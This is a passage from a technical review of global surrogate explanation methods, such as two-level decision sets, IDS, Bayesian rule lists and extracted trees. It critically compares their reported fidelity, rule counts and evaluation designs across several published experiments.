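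Antony, Sankaran and colleagues (2026), in *Learning High Coverage Discriminative Parsimonious Rulesets*, report IDS results with up to 1,530 candidate rules and, on another data set, 145,028 records. The code can therefore handle larger problems, but they do not report how long it took. Raising the mining threshold to speed up IDS also removes the rules for small groups, which can reduce fidelity.

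### Later objectives

Zhang and Gionis replace the seven terms of IDS with two, quality and diversity. Quality is higher for rules that cover many instances and whose instances have an unusual mix of labels. Diversity is the sum, over all pairs of rules, of the share of the instances they cover that only one of them covers. A greedy algorithm adds one rule at a time and is guaranteed to reach at least half of the best score possible with the candidates it sampled. It samples candidates at random, favoring rules that cover many uncovered instances of one label and few other instances, so it doesn't need to list every frequent condition.

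This objective has no added constants, and the empty set scores zero. However, the guarantee ensures little about quality at the setting Zhang and Gionis use in their main comparison, where each pair of rules that share no instances adds as much to the objective as the best single rule they sampled. Twenty rules that share no instances form 190 such pairs, while the quality of the 20 rules adds at most about as much as 20 pairs. Any 20 such rules would therefore reach about 90% of the optimum, however poor their labels.

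Antony and colleagues turn most of the goals into limits. They keep only candidate rules above a set accuracy and below a set width, then choose a fixed number of them to maximize cover, with no two overlapping by more than a set share. For a surrogate, the accuracy threshold would become a minimum rate at which each rule agrees with the black box, which is easier to choose than seven weights. Their main algorithm repeatedly takes the rule with the highest cover and discards the candidates that overlap it too much. On twelve data sets with real outcomes, its rules covered 97% of test instances on average.

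They recognize that their overlap limit is not a matroid, so they also propose a faster version that replaces the limit with a penalty on mean overlap. They claim that this version is submodular and reaches a quarter of the optimum, but it is not submodular, and a quarter of the optimum is a weak guarantee. Suppose that two rules share 18 instances. Their mean overlap is 2 × 18 / 2² = 9, and adding a third rule that shares no instances with them lowers it to 36/3² = 4, a gain of 5. Adding the same rule to only one of the first two gains nothing, because the mean overlap is zero before and after. Submodularity does not allow the larger set to gain more. The guarantee is weak because the penalty is subtracted from N and has a weight of at least 1 in their experiments, so any single rule already scores at least half of the optimum.

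### Exact solutions

Other researchers avoid approximation by computing the smallest decision set that labels every training instance correctly. Yu and colleagues did this with a SAT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula can be true. Their formula can be true only if a perfect decision set of a given size exists. The formula grows with the product of that size, the number of instances and the number of features, so the method is limited to small problems.

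*A Scalable Two Stage Approach to Computing Optimal Decision Sets* computes decision sets in two stages. For each label, a solver first lists rules that cover at least one instance with that label and none with the other, starting with the shortest. It skips any rule whose instances are all covered by a single earlier rule, which reduces the average list from about 19,600 rules to 564. An integer program then picks the smallest set of these rules that covers every instance. When minimizing the number of rules, this method solved 802 of 1,065 benchmark problems within half an hour each, while the best earlier SAT-based method solved 578.

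The result is optimal on the training data, and the empty set cannot satisfy the requirement. The method suits a deterministic black box, whose labels always allow a perfect fit, but that fit may take far too many rules. For the ten-symptom black box, a perfect set trained on all 1,024 combinations needs 462 rules, because it includes rules for both labels. The method also does not limit overlap, which the paper leaves to future work. Versions that accept some errors in exchange for shorter rule sets are much easier to compute, and those are the versions that could be used to trace a trade-off curve.

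## The 2017 and 2019 comparisons of LIME, IDS, BDL and two-level decision sets

The guarantees for BETA and MUSE are too weak to be useful, so the case for these methods depends on experiments. Both papers use the same task, copying a neural network that predicts depression, and compare against adapted versions of LIME, IDS and BDL.

### The set-up

Lakkaraju and colleagues used depression data on 33,458 people from an online health records portal. Each person is labeled "depression" or "healthy", with features such as age, BMI, smoking, current ailments and family medical history. They trained a five-layer neural network on the data, then trained two baselines, IDS and BDL, on the network's labels. The third baseline, LIME-DS, fits decision sets around single instances. Lakkaraju and Caruana had used the same data and also a five-layer network in 2017, and their comparison also included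 LIME's original linear models and BETA-LM.

Only the 2019 paper gives settings.

| Method | What controls complexity | How the researchers set it |
|---|---|---|
| MUSE | Limits of 20 rules, 5 descriptors and 7 predicates per descriptor or inner condition, plus five weights | Fixed limits, tuned weights |
| IDS | Seven weights | Tuned in the same way |
| BDL | A prior centered on roughly 20 rules and 7 predicates per rule | Fixed to match MUSE's limits |
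| LIME-DS | Not reported | Not reported |

Lakkaraju and colleagues set aside 5% of the data, about 1,673 people, for tuning and lowered the weights until cover, overlap or agreement no longer met its threshold. MUSE, IDS and BDL all chose from conditions mined at the 1% threshold, which is 335 people in this dataset.

Unlike MUSE and IDS, BDL was not tuned. Letham and colleagues suggest setting its priors to the length and width one expects the data to require, which may differ from MUSE's upper limits. Tuning the priors might have improved BDL's results.

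### What the two papers report

| Result | BETA, 2017 | MUSE, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement at an average of 10 predicates per rule | About 85% | About 80% |
| Predicates per rule that IDS, BDL and LIME-DS need for the same agreement | At least 20 | At least 20 |
| Best agreement for a given number of rules | BETA | MUSE and IDS |
| Neighborhoods needed for about 85% agreement | 5, against about 20 for LIME | Not reported |
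| Cover, for the two-level sets and IDS | 95% to 98% | 95% to 98% |
| Overlap, for the two-level sets and IDS | 1% to 2% | 1% to 2% |

The most secure of these results is that a two-level decision set averaging 10 predicates per rule can match a five-layer network's predictions for 80% to 85% of 33,458 people. This result doesn't depend on how well the baselines ran.

How impressive this fidelity is depends on how often the network gives its more common label, which neither paper reports. If the network called 78% of people healthy, a surrogate with no rules could call everyone healthy and agree with it 78% of the time, and MUSE's rules would add only 2 percentage points.

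The neighborhood result is the only fidelity comparison with the original form of LIME, which the 2019 paper omits. Lakkaraju and Caruana also plotted LIME-DS and BETA-LM by number of neighborhoods, but gave no numerical values for either.

### Shorter rules, but not fewer

The advantage of two-level decision sets over IDS is in the length of the rules. In 2017, Lakkaraju and Caruana wrote that BETA had consistently higher agreement at lower numbers of rules and lower average numbers of predicates. In 2019, Lakkaraju and colleagues claimed a clear lead for MUSE only on predicates per rule, and put MUSE and IDS together at the top on the number of rules.

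The number of rules and the number of predicates per rule appear on separate plots, so the published results don't establish how many predicates a reader has to read in total. Even if MUSE and IDS need the same number of rules and MUSE's are half as long, a MUSE surrogate may not have half as many predicates as an IDS surrogate with the same fidelity. It would if both had 20 rules, with 10 predicates per rule for MUSE and 20 for IDS (200 in total against 400). But the MUSE surrogate that reaches 80% fidelity with 10 predicates per rule may not be the one that reaches it with the fewest rules. It could have 20 rules of 10 predicates (200 in total) while an IDS surrogate with the same fidelity has 8 rules of 20 predicates (160 in total).

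The average number of predicates per rule can also fall while the total rises. If a decision set has five rules of 20 predicates each, adding ten rules of 5 predicates each lowers the average from 20 to 10 but raises the total from 100 to 150. The researchers had the data to plot fidelity against total predicates, which would have resolved this ambiguity.

The measure disadvantages MUSE in one respect, because it counts a descriptor's predicates again for every rule under it. A surrogate with 20 rules under five descriptors, with 3 predicates in each descriptor and 7 in each inner condition, has 200 predicates by this measure but only 155 as written.

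### From 85% to 80%

The 2017 and 2019 papers use the same objective, search algorithm and data, and each describes the black box as a five-layer network. But agreement at 10 predicates per rule falls from about 85% in the 2017 paper to about 80% in the 2019 paper, and Lakkaraju and colleagues do not explain why. They may have retrained the network, changed the limits or read a different point off the curve.

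Sampling error in the choice of people is too small to explain the drop. With 33,458 people, the margin of error on an agreement rate of 80% is about 0.4 percentage points. The papers don't report intervals or, more importantly, variation between runs. BDL samples its lists at random, the published version of IDS ends with a random draw, and a retrained network may label some people differently. If the drop comes from a second run of the same experiment, results can move by five points between runs. That is a third of the height of the 2019 plot of fidelity against predicates, whose axis runs from 0.70 to 0.85.

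The 80% figure also fits poorly with the tuning procedure. If the agreement threshold was 85%, as the researchers presumably intended, tuning should have rejected a surrogate with 80% fidelity. The small validation set's margin of error is only about 1.7 points, which is too little to explain the gap. The points on the curves therefore probably come from other settings, which the paper does not list.

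The papers should not count as two independent confirmations of the twofold difference in rule length. They report identical results for their user studies, down to the tenth of a second, so they share at least part of their experimental work.

### Limits, axes and the length of the baselines' rules

The axes of the 2019 plots run to 150 rules and 75 predicates per rule, but MUSE's stated limits allow at most 20 rules and 14 predicates per rule. MUSE cannot have points beyond these values unless Lakkaraju and colleagues raised the limits for the plots, and they mention no other limits.

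The figure of at least 20 predicates per rule is also hard to reconcile with how IDS works. Each IDS rule uses a single mined condition, so an average of 20 requires at least one condition with 20 or more predicates. Apriori would also have to keep every shorter condition made from those predicates, which gives at least 1,048,575 conditions and, with two labels, more than two million candidate rules. The largest IDS run described earlier had 1,530 candidate rules. Lakkaraju and colleagues may have trimmed the list before running IDS, but they do not describe doing so.

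Rules this long are unusual for IDS, whose published model for six diseases averaged 3.17 predicates per rule. Suppose 20 rules cover 95% of people with almost no overlap, so a typical rule covers 4.75%. If that rule has 20 predicates, each one excludes on average only about 14% of the people who satisfied the predicates before it. If it has 10, each excludes about 26%. Many of the predicates in the longer rule must be conditions that most people meet, such as not having some uncommon ailment. Part of MUSE's advantage may come from leaving out predicates that exclude few people.

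BDL's figure depends on whether the researchers counted a list's predicates cumulatively, as in the 2016 IDS paper, and they do not say. If they did, a list with 19 lines of two predicates each would average 20, although no line is hard to read. Otherwise, BDL's lines must have averaged 20 or more predicates. BDL's prior gives each rule a probability of about 1 in 22,500 of having that many predicates, so the data would have had to override the prior repeatedly.

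The plot's axis is weak evidence that predicates were counted cumulatively. It ends at 75, and a list of the size the prior favors, 20 lines of 7 predicates each, averages 7 predicates per line as written and 73.5 cumulatively. Until the counting convention is known, the claim that MUSE's rules are half as long as BDL's has little value. The comparison with IDS doesn't have this problem, since both MUSE and IDS produce unordered rules.

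### Cover and overlap

Low overlap and high cover result partly from the tuning. For both IDS and MUSE, tuning stops before cover falls below 95% or before more than 5% of people satisfy several rules. Cover of 95% to 98% is therefore close to the minimum the researchers required. Still, both methods can meet the requirement on these data, and overlap was below the permitted 5%.

They cannot hold for every size on the plot. Each IDS rule applies to at least 1% of people, so with 150 rules the average person would satisfy at least 1.5 of them. If only 2% of people satisfied more than one rule, those people would have to satisfy at least 26 rules on average.

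The one BETA surrogate that Lakkaraju and Caruana print has seven rules and 35 predicates, an average of 5 per rule, which is half the rule length in the headline result. They do not report its fidelity. People who have no past depression and are not tired satisfy none of its rules, except for some women aged 50 or over. The rules could cover 95% of the data only if these uncovered people made up at most 5% of it, which seems unlikely in data that include healthy men and younger women. The printed rules are probably an illustration or an excerpt, so they don't show what a surrogate with 85% fidelity looks like.

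### Other data and other black boxes

The published version of the 2019 paper has curves only for the depression data and the five-layer network. Its authors write that they found similar results for other data and other kinds of black box. The version on the conference's website backs this up with an appendix containing six more plots, two for each of these pairs:

- records of 86,152 defendants and whether they got bail, with a ten-layer neural network;
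- the same bail records, with gradient boosted trees (an ensemble in which each tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones);
- records of 21,713 high school students and whether they graduated on time, graduated late or dropped out, with a support vector machine, which separates the labels by a boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples.

The evidence therefore covers four pairs of data set and black box rather than one, but only in plots, since the appendix gives no numerical fidelity values. In its three plots, the axis for predicates per rule ends at 20 instead of 75, so they can't show how the baselines perform with longer rules. Lakkaraju and colleagues also list random forests and decision trees among the models they explained, but neither version has a curve for them.

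The papers do not describe a held-out test set for any of the curves, and it is hard to say which method this favors. Longer rules can usually fit more chance features of the data, which would favor the baselines. But every IDS rule applies to at least 335 people in the depression data, while MUSE joins two mined conditions and can produce rules that cover smaller groups. Overfitting is probably mild for both methods with 20 rules and more than 33,000 people, but it could matter more at 150 rules.

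### Where the shorter rules come from

Lakkaraju and colleagues say MUSE is compact because its nested format lets the search choose descriptors and inner conditions separately. The format alone cannot explain the result, because a MUSE surrogate rewritten as an ordinary decision set has the same fidelity and average number of predicates. IDS could therefore match it if IDS's candidates include the descriptors joined with their inner conditions.

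The difference must come from how each method finds its rules. MUSE has more candidates because it can join any two mined conditions. It also has a different objective and a hard limit on width, while IDS only penalizes length. To separate these causes, a researcher could give IDS the joined conditions as candidates and the same limit of 14 predicates. If the gap closed, a user could get the same benefit from IDS with better settings.

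The closest experiment to such a test was on customized explanations. Lakkaraju and colleagues picked random features to represent a user's interests and had MUSE build its descriptors from them. For comparison, they grouped people by their combination of values for those features and ran IDS or BDL within each group. They repeated this 100 times with different features and averaged the results at equal fidelity.

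| MUSE compared with | Fewer rules | Narrower rules |
|---|---|---|
| IDS run within each group | 22.02% | 17.53% |
| BDL run within each group | 38.39% | 26.28% |

These are the only figures in either paper that measure both kinds of complexity at the same fidelity. If the two reductions multiply, MUSE has about 36% fewer predicates in total than the IDS variant and 55% fewer than the BDL variant. This is a rough estimate, because the product of averages need not equal the average of the products.

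In the main comparison, MUSE's rules were about half as long as those of IDS and no fewer in number. Here they are only 17.53% shorter, but there are also 22.02% fewer of them. The difference in length may be smaller because the IDS variant's rules don't need to repeat the features that define their group. This would suggest that dividing people into groups first gives IDS much of the benefit of a two-level set. Lakkaraju and colleagues do not say whether they counted the conditions that define the groups, so the comparison of lengths may somewhat favor either method.

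They conclude that choosing the regions and rules jointly matters. The experiment partly supports this, but its design puts the baselines at a disadvantage. Three yes/no features produce eight groups, and the variants must learn a separate model for each, even where the network treats several groups alike, while MUSE can use fewer regions. A fairer baseline would merge groups with similar rules before counting. The paper also omits the data set, the number of features drawn in each run, the level of fidelity and the spread across the 100 runs, so the second decimal place in these percentages means little.

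## Whether the ranking holds in other experiments

MUSE, which produces two-level decision sets, ranked first in the experiments that introduced it. In similar comparisons by other researchers, different methods ranked first and MUSE sometimes came last. Differences in the data and the black box explain some of these reversals, but others probably come from how the researchers set up the methods they were trying to beat.

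### Extracted trees against rule lists and decision sets

Bastani and colleagues compared their extracted trees with rule lists and decision sets on two black boxes. One was a random forest that predicts diabetes risk from 384 features, trained on 404 patients. The other was a controller that balances a pole on a cart by pushing left or right, based on four continuous measurements. From each they extracted a tree with 31 nodes (15 tests and 16 leaves). They trained the decision sets with IDS and the rule lists with a later, faster version of BDL, using the original researchers' code. They scored the models by median F1 on held-out data, as in their other tests.

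The trees had higher fidelity on both tasks, especially on the cart task. But IDS produced no result for the diabetes data, probably because its code could not handle hundreds of features. The evidence against decision sets therefore comes only from the cart task, which had 100 training and 100 test instances.

The cart comparison was also uneven. The trees received the four original measurements, but the rule learners need yes/no conditions, so Bastani and colleagues cut the measurements into intervals, producing 28 inputs. They suspect that the extra inputs made the rule learners overfit.

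The intervals should not have hidden any of the controller's behavior, because the controller was built on the same intervals and should take the same action throughout each one. But they could make a decision set use many rules to describe a simple boundary. If a measurement has seven intervals and the controller pushes right in the top four, a tree needs only one test. If each predicate names a single interval, a decision set needs four rules, or 16 if the controller pushes right only when two measurements are both in their top four intervals.

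The diabetes tree was also much larger than the rule list, and the comparison across formats included only one size of tree.

The trees also learned from far more labels. Their learner first fits a mixture of Gaussians (bell-shaped distributions) to the training inputs, as a model of what inputs look like. To split a leaf, it draws fresh inputs that satisfy every test on the path to that leaf, labels them with the black box f, and chooses the feature i and threshold t with the largest gain,

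G(i, t) = H(C) − H(C and xᵢ ≤ t) − H(C and xᵢ > t).

Here C is the condition for reaching the leaf, and H(C) = Pr[C] × (1 − Σ_y Pr[f(x) = y | C]²) measures how mixed the labels are there. Suppose the black box calls 20 of 100 patients high risk, and all 20 are among the 40 patients aged 50 or over. Before any split, H is 1 − 0.2² − 0.8² = 0.32. After a split at age 50, the younger group contributes 0 and the older group contributes 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the gain is 0.12.

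For the diabetes forest, each split used at least 1,000 fresh inputs, so 15 splits used at least 15,000 labels. Bastani and colleagues mention no fresh inputs for the rule learners, which would leave the rule list with data from 404 patients. The trees may have ranked higher because of this extra data rather than their structure.

The comparison with the older tree-copying method shows part of this effect separately. The older method uses the same mixture of Gaussians but draws from the whole distribution and discards every input that misses the leaf. If one input in a thousand reaches a leaf, the method needs about a million draws to collect a thousand samples. Sampling directly within the leaf avoids this waste and also made the trees more stable. With 20,000 samples, two trees extracted this way had the same test at 67% of corresponding nodes on average, compared with 25% for the older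 method.

Bastani and colleagues prove that, as the number of samples increases, their tree converges to the one the greedy procedure would build with unlimited data. This supports the claim of stability, but the greedy tree may be a poor copy of the black box.

The fidelity gain from active sampling varies. On the six other classification problems where Bastani and colleagues report F1, their trees beat CART's by 0.003 to 0.082. The smallest gain was for a random forest that classifies skin diseases, and the largest was for one trained on 97 prostate cancer records.

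### Active sampling for decision sets

A fairer test would let decision sets query the black box too. Lu and Ester (2019) did this in *An Active Approach for Model Interpretation* with Active Decision Set Induction (ADS). ADS maximizes the agreement rate minus 0.01 for each rule, so a new rule has to add more than one percentage point of agreement. At each step, it considers adding, deleting or editing a rule. If it is unclear which of the two most promising changes is better, ADS creates new instances that satisfy the rules in question, labels them with the black box, and continues until one change is clearly better.

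The black box was a five-layer neural network trained on Adult, a set of 48,842 census records, to predict whether people earn more than $50,000 a year. The scores below are for the held-out tenth of the data. The total number of conditions is the number of rules times their reported average length. One condition can allow a range or a list of values.

| Surrogate | Rules | Conditions in total | F1 | Agreement |
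|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADS | 24 | 105 | 0.741 | 89.7% |
| Same search, extra instances added beforehand | 28 | 82 | 0.735 | 89.5% |
| Same search, no extra instances | 29 | 70 | 0.690 | 88.4% |
| Bayesian rule sets, extra instances added beforehand | 57 | 220 | 0.709 | 88.2% |
| Bastani and colleagues' tree method | 24 | 129 | 0.357 | 82.9% |
| Anchors (local rules merged into a global set) | 24 | 189 | 0.205 | 80.7% |

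Lu and Ester conclude that querying during the search is better than enlarging the data beforehand, but their results support this only weakly. Adding the instances beforehand raises F1 from 0.690 to 0.735, and querying during the search adds another 0.006. They also write that ADS beats the baselines on every measure of interpretability, but the version without queries has a third fewer conditions.

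The reported precision and recall imply that the network gives its rarer label to about 21.4% of people, so a surrogate with no rules would agree with it on 78.6%. The 24 rules of ADS add about 11 points to that. Another network with five hidden layers, trained to copy the first, reached only 94.3% even with the extra instances. That is a gain of about 16 points, and by that standard 11 points is good for 24 rules.

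The tree method's score is hard to reconcile with other results. State and colleagues also used Adult, and an ordinary tree with at most eight leaves matched XGBoost on 92.1% of held-out people. XGBoost is itself made of trees, so a tree may copy it more easily than it copies a neural network, but this probably doesn't explain the whole gap between 92.1% with eight leaves and 82.9% with 24 rules. Lu and Ester forced the tree method to return the same number of rules as ADS, and its rules found only 22% of the people to whom the network gave the rarer label. One possible cause of the tree method's poor results is the Gaussian model of the inputs, which may suit census categories badly. Lu and Ester found that estimating the input distribution gave their own method little benefit.

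Larger surrogates did better in the same experiment. A Bayesian rule list with 107 rules had an F1 of 0.751, and CART reached 0.797 with 4,406 rules. CART used about 180 times as many rules as ADS and had an F1 0.056 higher.

### MUSE in other researchers' experiments

*Information-theoretic Evolution of Model Agnostic Global Explanations* (Verma, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) compared MUSE with MAGIX on ten data sets. MAGIX collects conditions from LIME's explanations of individual predictions, then uses a genetic algorithm to combine them into rules for each label. The algorithm keeps and recombines the fittest rules over many generations. The black boxes were random forests for numerical data and gradient boosted trees for the rest.

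A rule's fitness is the mutual information between satisfying the rule and receiving the rule's label from the black box, with a minus sign if the rule makes the label less likely. In one example, a black box gives label 0 to 1,600 of 2,000 instances. A rule for label 0 that covers 1,000 instances and is right about 800 of them has a fitness of 0, because its 80% accuracy only matches the overall rate of label 0. A rule that covers 600 instances and is right about all of them has a fitness of 0.118. An F1 score that combines precision and coverage would rank the first rule higher, at 0.615 to 0.545.

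To compare methods using the same number of rules, Verma and colleagues repeatedly picked the rule from each method's output that raised fidelity most on a validation set. They then scored the selected rules on held-out data. MAGIX had the highest fidelity on seven of the ten data sets with 5 rules and on eight with 20. The table shows results for three of the ten data sets. "Apriori" means that they applied the same selection step directly to rules mined with Apriori.

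| Data | Rules | MAGIX | MUSE | Apriori | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBA players | 5 | 72.8% | 75.8% | 78.4% | 45.2% |
| NBA players | 20 | 81.7% | 76.1% | 79.9% | 57.5% |
| Chess endgames | 5 | 67.8% | 24.9% | 67.2% | 49.4% |
| Chess endgames | 20 | 76.5% | 28.1% | 67.8% | 65.1% |
| Mushrooms | 5 | 96.9% | 75.8% | 81.3% | 91.6% |
| Mushrooms | 20 | 98.0% | 76.5% | 81.6% | 91.6% |

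On the NBA data the curves cross. Apriori is best with 5 rules and MAGIX with 20.

The low scores for MUSE and the trees are partly due to the scoring method. Verma and colleagues used no default label, so every uncovered instance counted as an error. The NBA data have only two labels, so giving every player the more common one should match the black box about half the time or more. The tree's five rules matched it on only 45.2% of players. These rules were paths taken from a larger tree, which had been tuned for the fidelity of the whole tree. Each instance follows exactly one path, so discarding the other paths leaves their instances without a label. A tree grown with only five leaves would label every player.

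Restoring MUSE's default label would help it too. But neither method had a default label in the comparison with Apriori, and MUSE still scored lower on nine of the ten data sets with 20 rules. Part of the reason may be that each MUSE rule joins two mined conditions and so tends to cover fewer cases.

In another experiment, Verma and colleagues gave MUSE's search the conditions that LIME had found. With 20 rules, MUSE's fidelity on a shellfish data set rose from 19.5% to 67.1%, which suggests that the mined conditions had limited it. On the chess data, however, its fidelity fell from 28.1% to 17.8%. Using the same LIME conditions, MAGIX scored higher than MUSE on nine of the ten data sets and tied on the tenth, so its search or objective also contributed to its lead.

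Comparing methods by rule count favors MAGIX, because one of its conditions can list several values, such as "country is the US or India". Verma and colleagues do not report how many conditions its rules contain. MAGIX's lead over the tree also depends on the test inputs. On Statlog, a set of 58,000 numerical records, its 20 rules matched the black box on 99.6% of ordinary samples, against 93.9% for the tree. When Verma and colleagues drew every feature uniformly from its range, agreement with the black box fell to 33.0% for MAGIX and 46.9% for the tree.

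Moradi and Samwald compared MUSE and LIME with their own method, which uses "confident itemsets", combinations of feature values to which the black box usually gives the same label. To label an instance, the method adds up, for each label, the confidence of every matching itemset and picks the label with the highest total. A reader has to add up the same scores, so an itemset is more like a weight in a linear model than a rule that stands alone.

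The method also requires every part of an itemset to meet the confidence threshold by itself. The black box in the earlier example labels patients high risk if they are at least 50 and either smoke or do not exercise. In that group of 100 patients, half of those aged 50 or over were high risk, so "age is at least 50" has a confidence of only 50%. With a threshold of 70%, the method rejects that condition and never tests "age is at least 50 and the patient does not exercise", although that combination is always right.

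The table gives fidelity for explanations of whole labels. The figures for the first three data sets are averages over a neural network, a support vector machine and gradient boosted trees. For the fourth data set, the black box is a neural network that sorts questions into 50 types.

| Data | Confident itemsets | MUSE | LIME, best setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.851 | 0.842 | 0.807 |
| Compas (defendants) | 0.842 | 0.829 | 0.811 |
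| Thyroid disease | 0.829 | 0.800 | 0.837 |
| TREC (questions) | 0.887 | 0.780 | 0.857 |

MUSE keeps its lead over LIME on Adult and Compas but loses it on the other two datasets. Frequent conditions are a poor starting point for text because the most common words do little to identify the type of question. The result on TREC also depends on how many features LIME uses per label. LIME scores 0.694 with 20 features, below MUSE, and 0.839 with 30. Since TREC has 50 labels, using 30 features per label can add up to 1,500 weights.

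Moradi and Samwald also combined the explanations into one global explanation of TREC and measured the size needed for 76% fidelity. Their method needed 40 itemsets, LIME 70 weighted features and MUSE 80 itemsets. These counts are only a rough guide to length because itemsets and weighted features take different work to read. The fidelity scores may also be somewhat high for all three methods because the surrogates were not tested on new data.

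### Global rules for graph classifiers

In 2026, Cavalcante and Rocha compared their rule-extraction method, AXSGC, with an earlier one called LogicXGNN. They reported that AXSGC had higher fidelity with far fewer rules on three of four data sets. Their black box is a simple graph convolution, which labels a document in a citation network by combining its words with those of documents up to two links away and applying a linear score. Both methods extract rules from decision trees with a maximum depth of 12.

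| Data | AXSGC: fidelity | Rules | Conditions in total | LogicXGNN: fidelity | Rules | Conditions in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAShapes (synthetic) | 100% | 6 | 15 | 100% | 4 | 7 |
| Cora | 90.7% | 77 | 620 | 78.6% | 318 | 2,992 |
| Citeseer | 83.5% | 72 | 683 | 76.6% | 445 | 4,290 |
| PubMed | 99.9% | 31 | 131 | 69.7% | 153 | 1,166 |

The total number of conditions is again the number of rules multiplied by their average length. On Cora, the ten AXSGC rules with the widest coverage apply to 79.8% of documents, against 34.6% for LogicXGNN's top ten, so someone who reads only those ten AXSGC rules learns about most of the data. On BAShapes, LogicXGNN is better because it has the same fidelity as AXSGC with about half as many conditions.

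These fidelity figures are hard to interpret because AXSGC uses the black box's own prediction to build its predicates. For each document, AXSGC starts with all the words within two links and deletes any word that isn't needed to guarantee the predicted label. A word that counts against that label never helps to guarantee it, so AXSGC always deletes it. With only two labels, every remaining word would favor the predicted one, so any single word would reveal the prediction. With more labels, each remaining word still favors the predicted label over at least one other. Some of the 99.9% on PubMed, which has three labels, may therefore come from information about the prediction that AXSGC puts into its predicates. LogicXGNN's predicates use the classifier's internal values but do not start from the predicted label.

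Even without this problem, the Cora result would not show that higher fidelity requires no loss of interpretability. Let F(k) be the highest fidelity that any set of at most k rules can reach with a given stock of predicates. If 77 rules reach 90.7%, then F(77) is at least 90.7%, and so is F(318). A method that reaches 78.6% with 318 rules from the same stock is therefore at least 12.1 points below what that many rules could achieve. When one method reaches higher fidelity with fewer rules, either it has a better learner or the other method is a weak baseline. The trade-off is the amount by which F(318) exceeds F(77), which this comparison does not measure.

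Results from a single method at several sizes are better evidence of the trade-off. On the Adult dataset, State and colleagues' trees of depth 3, 4 and 5 matched XGBoost's predictions for 92.1%, 94.0% and 94.8% of people. Each extra level doubles the maximum number of leaves, from 8 to 16 to 32, but the gain in agreement falls from 1.9 points to 0.8. Agreement also depends heavily on the data. At depth 3, the same method reached 98.3% on one set of credit records and only 76.7% on another.

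### Surrogates that match exactly

Some methods require perfect fidelity on every possible input, rather than trading some fidelity for interpretability. Vidal and Ferry describe two for ensembles of decision trees. The first is an exact version of born-again trees, which Vidal and a co-author published in 2020. It replaces the ensemble with one tree that always gives the same label. Breiman and Shang proposed the original born-again trees in 1996, and theirs is the older tree-copying method in Bastani and colleagues' comparison. The second, functionally identical pruning, keeps some of the ensemble's trees and gives them new weights. It starts with a few inputs on which the pruned and original ensembles must agree, then searches for an input on which they differ. If it finds one, it adds that input to the requirements and solves the problem again, repeating until no such input exists.

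The size of an exact copy depends on how the original trees interact. The earlier ten-symptom black box is an ensemble of ten trees. Each tree tests one symptom, and the ensemble flags a patient when at least five trees vote to do so. The ensemble has 10 tests, but an exact single tree needs 461. Pruning cannot remove any of the ten trees, because every symptom decides the label of some patients.

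A tree that reproduces an ensemble exactly never needs more than one leaf for each cell into which the ensemble's thresholds divide the input space. With 10 thresholds on each of 7 features, there are 11⁷ cells, or about 19.5 million. The tree needs far fewer leaves if neighboring cells mostly share a label, but an exact surrogate can still be too large to read.

Vidal and Ferry also describe newer methods that require a match only on part of the input space. One from 2026 limits the guarantee to inputs that resemble the data, and another also leaves out inputs on which the ensemble's prediction is uncertain. These limits can make the surrogate much smaller. If real patients never had more than four of the ten symptoms, a surrogate with no rules would be an exact copy for all of them. It would be wrong about every patient with five or more, so the guarantee depends on an accurate description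 of which patients are realistic.

### Which results can be compared

| Study | Black box | Data | Fidelity measure | Complexity measure | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Random forest | Diabetes | F1, held out | Nodes in the tree | Their tree, over a rule list |
| Bastani and colleagues | Controller | Cart and pole | F1, held out | Nodes in the tree | Their tree, over a rule list and IDS |
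| Lu and Ester | Neural network | Adult | F1 and agreement, held out | Rules, conditions per rule | ADS, among small rule sets |
| Verma and colleagues | Random forests, boosted trees | Ten data sets | Agreement, with uncovered instances as errors | Rules | MAGIX on most |
| Moradi and Samwald | Four kinds of classifier | Three tables, three text sets | Agreement for each label | Itemsets or features | Confident itemsets on all but thyroid disease |
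| State and colleagues | XGBoost | Adult and four credit data sets | Agreement, held out | Tree depth | No rival surrogate |
| Cavalcante and Rocha | Simple graph convolution | Four graphs | Agreement, held out | Rules, conditions per rule | AXSGC on three of four |

The numbers in different rows cannot be compared directly. Three studies use Adult, but their surrogates copy different black boxes, and Moradi and Samwald also measure fidelity differently. Within a row, the most controlled comparison is between ADS and its own variants, because the black box, data and format stay the same.

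We can still compare how a method ranks when it appears in several studies. MUSE ranks first in its designers' experiments but loses to the new method in both later studies that include it. The tree method of Bastani and colleagues ranks first in their own paper but does badly in Lu and Ester's. In every study here that includes a rival surrogate, the researchers' own new method ranks first overall. They had reason to tune it carefully, and they may have given less attention to rivals they ran themselves.

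## Whether fewer rules are easier to understand

The comparisons so far treat a surrogate with fewer rules or predicates as easier to understand. Researchers use these counts because counting is much easier than testing readers. But a lower count is useful only if it helps people read faster or make fewer mistakes, and the evidence from experiments with human readers is mixed.

Experiments on whether fewer rules are easier to understand can test how well people work out a surrogate's label from its rules and how well they predict the black box's label. A reader who relies on the surrogate can generally predict the black box correctly only by reading the rules correctly in a case where the two models agree. Most of these experiments test only whether people can read the rules.

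### Decision sets against decision lists

Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec tested 47 students from a data mining course at Stanford. Each student saw either a decision set from IDS or a decision list from BDL, both trained on real diagnoses of six diseases. The students answered ten true-or-false questions about whether a few facts about a patient were enough to be sure of a particular disease. In two further questions, they described in plain language the patients with a given disease according to the model.

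| Task | Measure | Decision set | Decision list |
|---|---|---|---|
| True or false | Correct answers | 97% | 82% |
| True or false | Seconds per question | 28.2 | 36.3 |
| Description | Correct answers | 81% | 17% |
| Description | Seconds per correct answer | 113.4 | 396.9 |
| Description | Words per correct answer | 31 | 121 |

The paper summarizes this as 17% higher accuracy and 22% less time on the true-or-false questions. For descriptions, its summary gives three times the accuracy, but its table shows nearly five times.

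The number of rules cannot explain these differences, because the set reported for these data had 12 rules and the list had 11. The smaller pair of models printed in the paper suggests that the number of predicates a reader has to use is a better explanation. In that pair, the set has 18 predicates and the list has only 10. To describe patients with depression, a reader of the set needs only its two depression rules, which have 5 predicates in total. In the list, depression appears on the second, fourth and sixth lines, so a full description also has to rule out the earlier lines for other diseases, which takes all 10 predicates.

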